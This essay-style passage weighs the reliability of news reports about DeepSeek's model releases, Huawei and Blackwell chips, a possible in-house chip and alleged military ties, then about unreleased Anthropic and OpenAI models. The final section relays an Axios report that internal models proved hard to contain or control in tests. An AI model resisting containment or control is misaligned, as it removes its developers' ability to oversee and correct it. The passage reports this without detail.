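Seven of these reports gave a release date, and only the one from April 2026 was right. Similarly, far more merger rumours lead to a bid within a year than within a month.

Some of the wrong reports may still have described DeepSeek's plans accurately. The company could have intended to release R2 in May 2025 and then failed to finish it. Phrases like "as soon as next week" also allow for a delay, although many readers will remember only the date. Whether the reporter was wrong or the company missed its schedule doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know when the next model will arrive. One in seven is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that the next rumoured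 date is right, though seven cases are very few and people may remember the failures better than the successes.

The evidence is much stronger for reports that DeepSeek was moving to Huawei chips for inference. When DeepSeek released V4, it said it expected to cut the price of V4-Pro once Huawei produced more Ascend 950s, according to Fortune (2026). On 1 December 2026 it published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models at large scale. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* reports that DeepInfer already serves DeepSeek's users on Ascend 950s. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in promoting such news, but anyone with the chips can run the published code and test its speed.

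This success is less impressive than it looks, because a commentator with no sources might have made the same prediction. Beijing was pressing companies to use Chinese chips, and Nvidia could not sell its best chips in China. The claim also had no deadline to miss.

DeepInfer supports Nvidia's SM100, the label for its data-centre Blackwell chips, as well as the Ascend 950. This is mild evidence that DeepSeek has Blackwells. The company would have little reason to support them in software written for its own services unless it used them somewhere, but it also publishes software for others, and many users outside China have these chips. The support doesn't indicate whether any Blackwells DeepSeek has are smuggled or rented.

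Reports about training on Huawei chips have been less reliable. In February 2026 the US official predicted that DeepSeek would publicly claim to have trained V4 on them, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. DeepSeek did not make that claim in its paper, but Huawei said its processors were used for part of V4-Flash's training, according to Business Day's *China’s DeepSeek sets sights high for own AI chip* (2026).

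Huawei had an obvious interest in saying so, and "part" could mean anything from a short test to most of the post-training. The statement is compatible with the evidence that V4-Flash began on a Blackwell. If the statement is true, someone who read only DeepSeek's paper would underestimate Huawei's role.

DeepSeek (2026) asked the public on the day it released V4 to rely only on its official accounts for news about the company. Anyone who followed this advice would have avoided six wrong dates, but the official accounts are much less useful for learning which chips DeepSeek has.

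### Traces that appear before a release

Developers sometimes leave signs of a new model before they announce it. In January 2026, programmers noticed the name "MODEL1" in code that DeepSeek had published on GitHub, a site for sharing software. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly prepares new flagship AI model ahead of Lunar New Year* (2026) reports that the name appeared beside "V32", the label for V3.2, and that the code handled memory and number formats differently for the two. Gülen (2026), in *DeepSeek reveals MODEL1 architecture in GitHub update ahead of V4*, counts 28 mentions of MODEL1 across 114 files.

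The programmers concluded that a model with a new architecture was coming, and V4 appeared three months later. The code contained no release date, and the mid-February forecast came from earlier press reports. Articles that printed this forecast alongside the programmers' conclusion made the date look better supported than it was.

DeepSeek's research papers were only partly reliable as a guide to V4's design. In the weeks before the discovery, the company had published one paper on mHC, a way of connecting a model's layers, and another on a memory module called Engram. V4 uses mHC but not Engram. OpenClawEco reports that Engram is meant for V5.

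DeepSeek gave an earlier clue in August 2025, when it said it had chosen V3.1's number format for Chinese chips that would be released soon. The Decoder pointed out that Huawei's best chip at the time, the 910C, had no built-in support for this 8-bit format. DeepSeek was evidently preparing for hardware that did not yet exist in quantity, and the Ascend 950 followed in 2026. The company's public statement was a better guide to its direction than most anonymous reports were.

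Chipmakers' early access to a model is a good sign that it is nearly finished. *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei* explains that chipmakers normally test a new model before its release so that it will run efficiently on their hardware. In late February 2026, two sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had given V4 to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers several weeks in advance but had not shown it to Nvidia or AMD. The release still came about two months after that report. Huawei's chips could run V4 immediately, which fits the report, although Huawei could also have managed that with less notice.

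A looser version of this inference failed completely. In June 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had sent R2's technical specifications to Chinese cloud companies so they could plan to host it. A developer can share specifications before a model is finished, but a chipmaker needs a working copy to tune its software.

Hiring has been more useful for predicting projects than for predicting release dates. DeepSeek's job adverts in Ulanqab appeared three months before the first report of its planned campus there. No similar advert is known to have predicted a model's release.

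The most misleading trace was Hunter Alpha, a model that someone put on the platform OpenRouter on 11 March 2026 without naming its developer. Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (2026) describes why many people took it for V4. It had the 1 trillion parameters and context window of 1 million tokens that rumours had predicted for V4, and its knowledge ended in May 2025, like that of DeepSeek's chatbot. The engineer Daniel Dewhurst thought its style of reasoning was probably the strongest sign. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests, disagreed because the model processed tokens differently from DeepSeek's models.

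Ozkul was right. The phone maker Xiaomi soon announced that Hunter Alpha was an early version of its own MiMo-V2-Pro, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. A former DeepSeek researcher, Luo Fuli, runs the team that built it, which might explain some of the resemblance. The match in size was not good evidence because it relied on a rumour about V4's size, and V4-Pro turned out to have 1.6 trillion parameters.

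Anonymous models can still be a real sign of a coming release, but it is hard to work out whose they are. In February the AI company Zhipu confirmed that one called Pony Alpha was part of its GLM-5 system, five days after developers began testing it.

### Is DeepSeek developing its own chip?

In July 2026 Reuters reported that DeepSeek was developing an inference chip. Its three sources, quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek developing its own AI chip, sources say*, said that the work was at an early stage and that the company was talking to chip designers, manufacturers and memory suppliers. One source said the work had begun about a year earlier.

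This seems to contradict what Liang reportedly told investors on 20 May. According to 윤, a journalist at the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, the leaked transcript quotes him as saying that DeepSeek needed to build its own computing cluster but had not yet decided whether to develop its own chip. It is odd that the founder was still undecided if the company had been developing one since mid-2025, ten months earlier.

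The most likely explanation is that the two accounts use "developing" differently. A company can hire a few engineers, ask manufacturers for prices and study designs for a year before it commits the large sums needed to produce a chip. Reuters' sources could call that work development even if Liang was truthful in saying that the company hadn't decided. DeepSeek may also have decided in the seven weeks between the meeting and the article.

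Liang also had a reason to be vague, because he was hoping for more chips from Huawei, which would not welcome a customer planning to compete with it. The transcript is probably genuine, but it could contain an error in this sentence.

The claim of a year's work is the weakest part of Reuters' story because it comes from one person. Sources may also have confused DeepSeek's work for Huawei with a chip of its own. In October The Information cited two people who said DeepSeek was helping shape the design of Huawei's future processors. An outsider who learned that DeepSeek's engineers were working on chip design might not know whose chip it was. But talks with manufacturers and memory companies would make little sense if DeepSeek was only advising Huawei, so this confusion probably doesn't explain the whole report.

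Two of the sources said that DeepSeek was recruiting chip designers without advertising the jobs. That may well be true, but it means that outsiders cannot treat a lack of adverts as evidence against the report. In November OhmyNews reported that part of DeepSeek's new funding would pay for an inference chip. This suggests that the company had decided to go ahead by then, unless the claim originated in the Reuters article.

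A decision to develop a chip would not guarantee a product. Designing a competitive chip usually takes years, and US restrictions keep Chinese designers away from the most advanced foreign factories and limit China's supply of high-bandwidth memory, so it would not be surprising if DeepSeek had nothing to show in 2027. A test chip or a contract with a manufacturer would be better evidence than a launch, and a prospectus might have to mention either one.

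### The allegation of military support

In June 2025 a senior US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. According to 3DTested's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*, the official said this support went "above and beyond" open access to DeepSeek's models. The distinction matters because the Chinese military can use DeepSeek's published models without the company's help.

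The official made the military allegation in the same interview as the claim that DeepSeek had large volumes of banned H100s. Three other sources told Reuters that the company did have some H100s, though far fewer than the 50,000 Alexandr Wang had alleged. 3DTested's account includes no other sources for the military claim. Support for one allegation does little to confirm another, because an official may have good intelligence on chip purchases but only an inference about military work.

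The official also said that DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of China's defence industry and its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Reuters later looked at such records itself and reported in *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025) that it had found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models and only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, found that procurement notices mentioning DeepSeek became more frequent during 2025.

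Reuters also examined patents and research papers. Beihang University, which does military aviation research, filed a patent that used DeepSeek to help swarms of drones choose how to respond to small, slow targets. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. Reuters could not establish whether all these products existed, and a patent shows only that the applicant wanted to protect an idea.

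These documents are good evidence that Chinese military organisations want DeepSeek's models, but very poor evidence that DeepSeek helps them. In a tender, a buyer describes what it wants and invites companies to supply it. If a PLA hospital asks for a server with DeepSeek installed, the winning contractor can download the model, install it and deliver the server. DeepSeek would receive no payment and might never learn of the sale. It released V4 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

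Many civilian bodies adopted the models in the same way. Dawn reported that by late February 2025, at least 13 Chinese city governments and 10 state-owned energy companies said they had deployed DeepSeek. Given such wide adoption, military buyers would probably have named DeepSeek in tenders even if the company had refused to work with them. If the chance of finding such tenders is 98% when DeepSeek cooperates with the PLA and 95% when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.03, and more tenders of the same kind would hardly raise it.

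A military needs little cooperation from a developer to use its model. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military chatbot on Llama, an American model that Meta had published for download. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and people generally didn't take the chatbot as a sign that the company was working for the PLA.

Better evidence of cooperation would be a contract DeepSeek itself had won, a patent or paper its employees had written with military researchers, or a model it had adapted for the PLA and never published. The documents Reuters described include none of these. Their absence is only weak evidence in DeepSeek's favour, because the PLA keeps its more sensitive contracts secret and a Chinese company could hardly refuse an informal request for advice.

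The 150 mentions in procurement records made the allegation sound well documented, but they support only the uncontroversial part of it. The rest depends on the official's statement alone. That statement should make a reader somewhat more inclined to believe the allegation, because a government may have intercepted messages or recruited informants that it cannot reveal.

### Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI

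American developers also keep their most important plans secret. On 24 November 2026, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones that were hard to contain or control in internal tests. It said many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

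The Axios report makes one claim about the models and another about employees' opinions. Axios could establish what employees feared by talking to enough of them, though "many" might mean twenty people or a thousand. Judging whether those fears were justified requires test results that outsiders have not seen. If the employees had all read the same results, they would count as one source about the models.

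In their responses, neither company denied having such models. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

These replies are more informative than DeepSeek's silence, because both companies regularly answer journalists and could have said the story was wrong. Anthropic had also just listed its shares, which made a false statement riskier. Ten days later, it published charts that included three internal models, which confirms that it had unreleased models but not that they were unsafe.

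However, a company has less reason to deny a report that makes its technology sound powerful than one that accuses it of a crime. A story about models too strong to release may frighten regulators, but it can also impress investors and recruits. The lack of denials is therefore moderate evidence that much stronger models exist. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous the models are, because a company that considered its employees' fears exaggerated might still prefer to talk about caution rather than argue with its staff in public.
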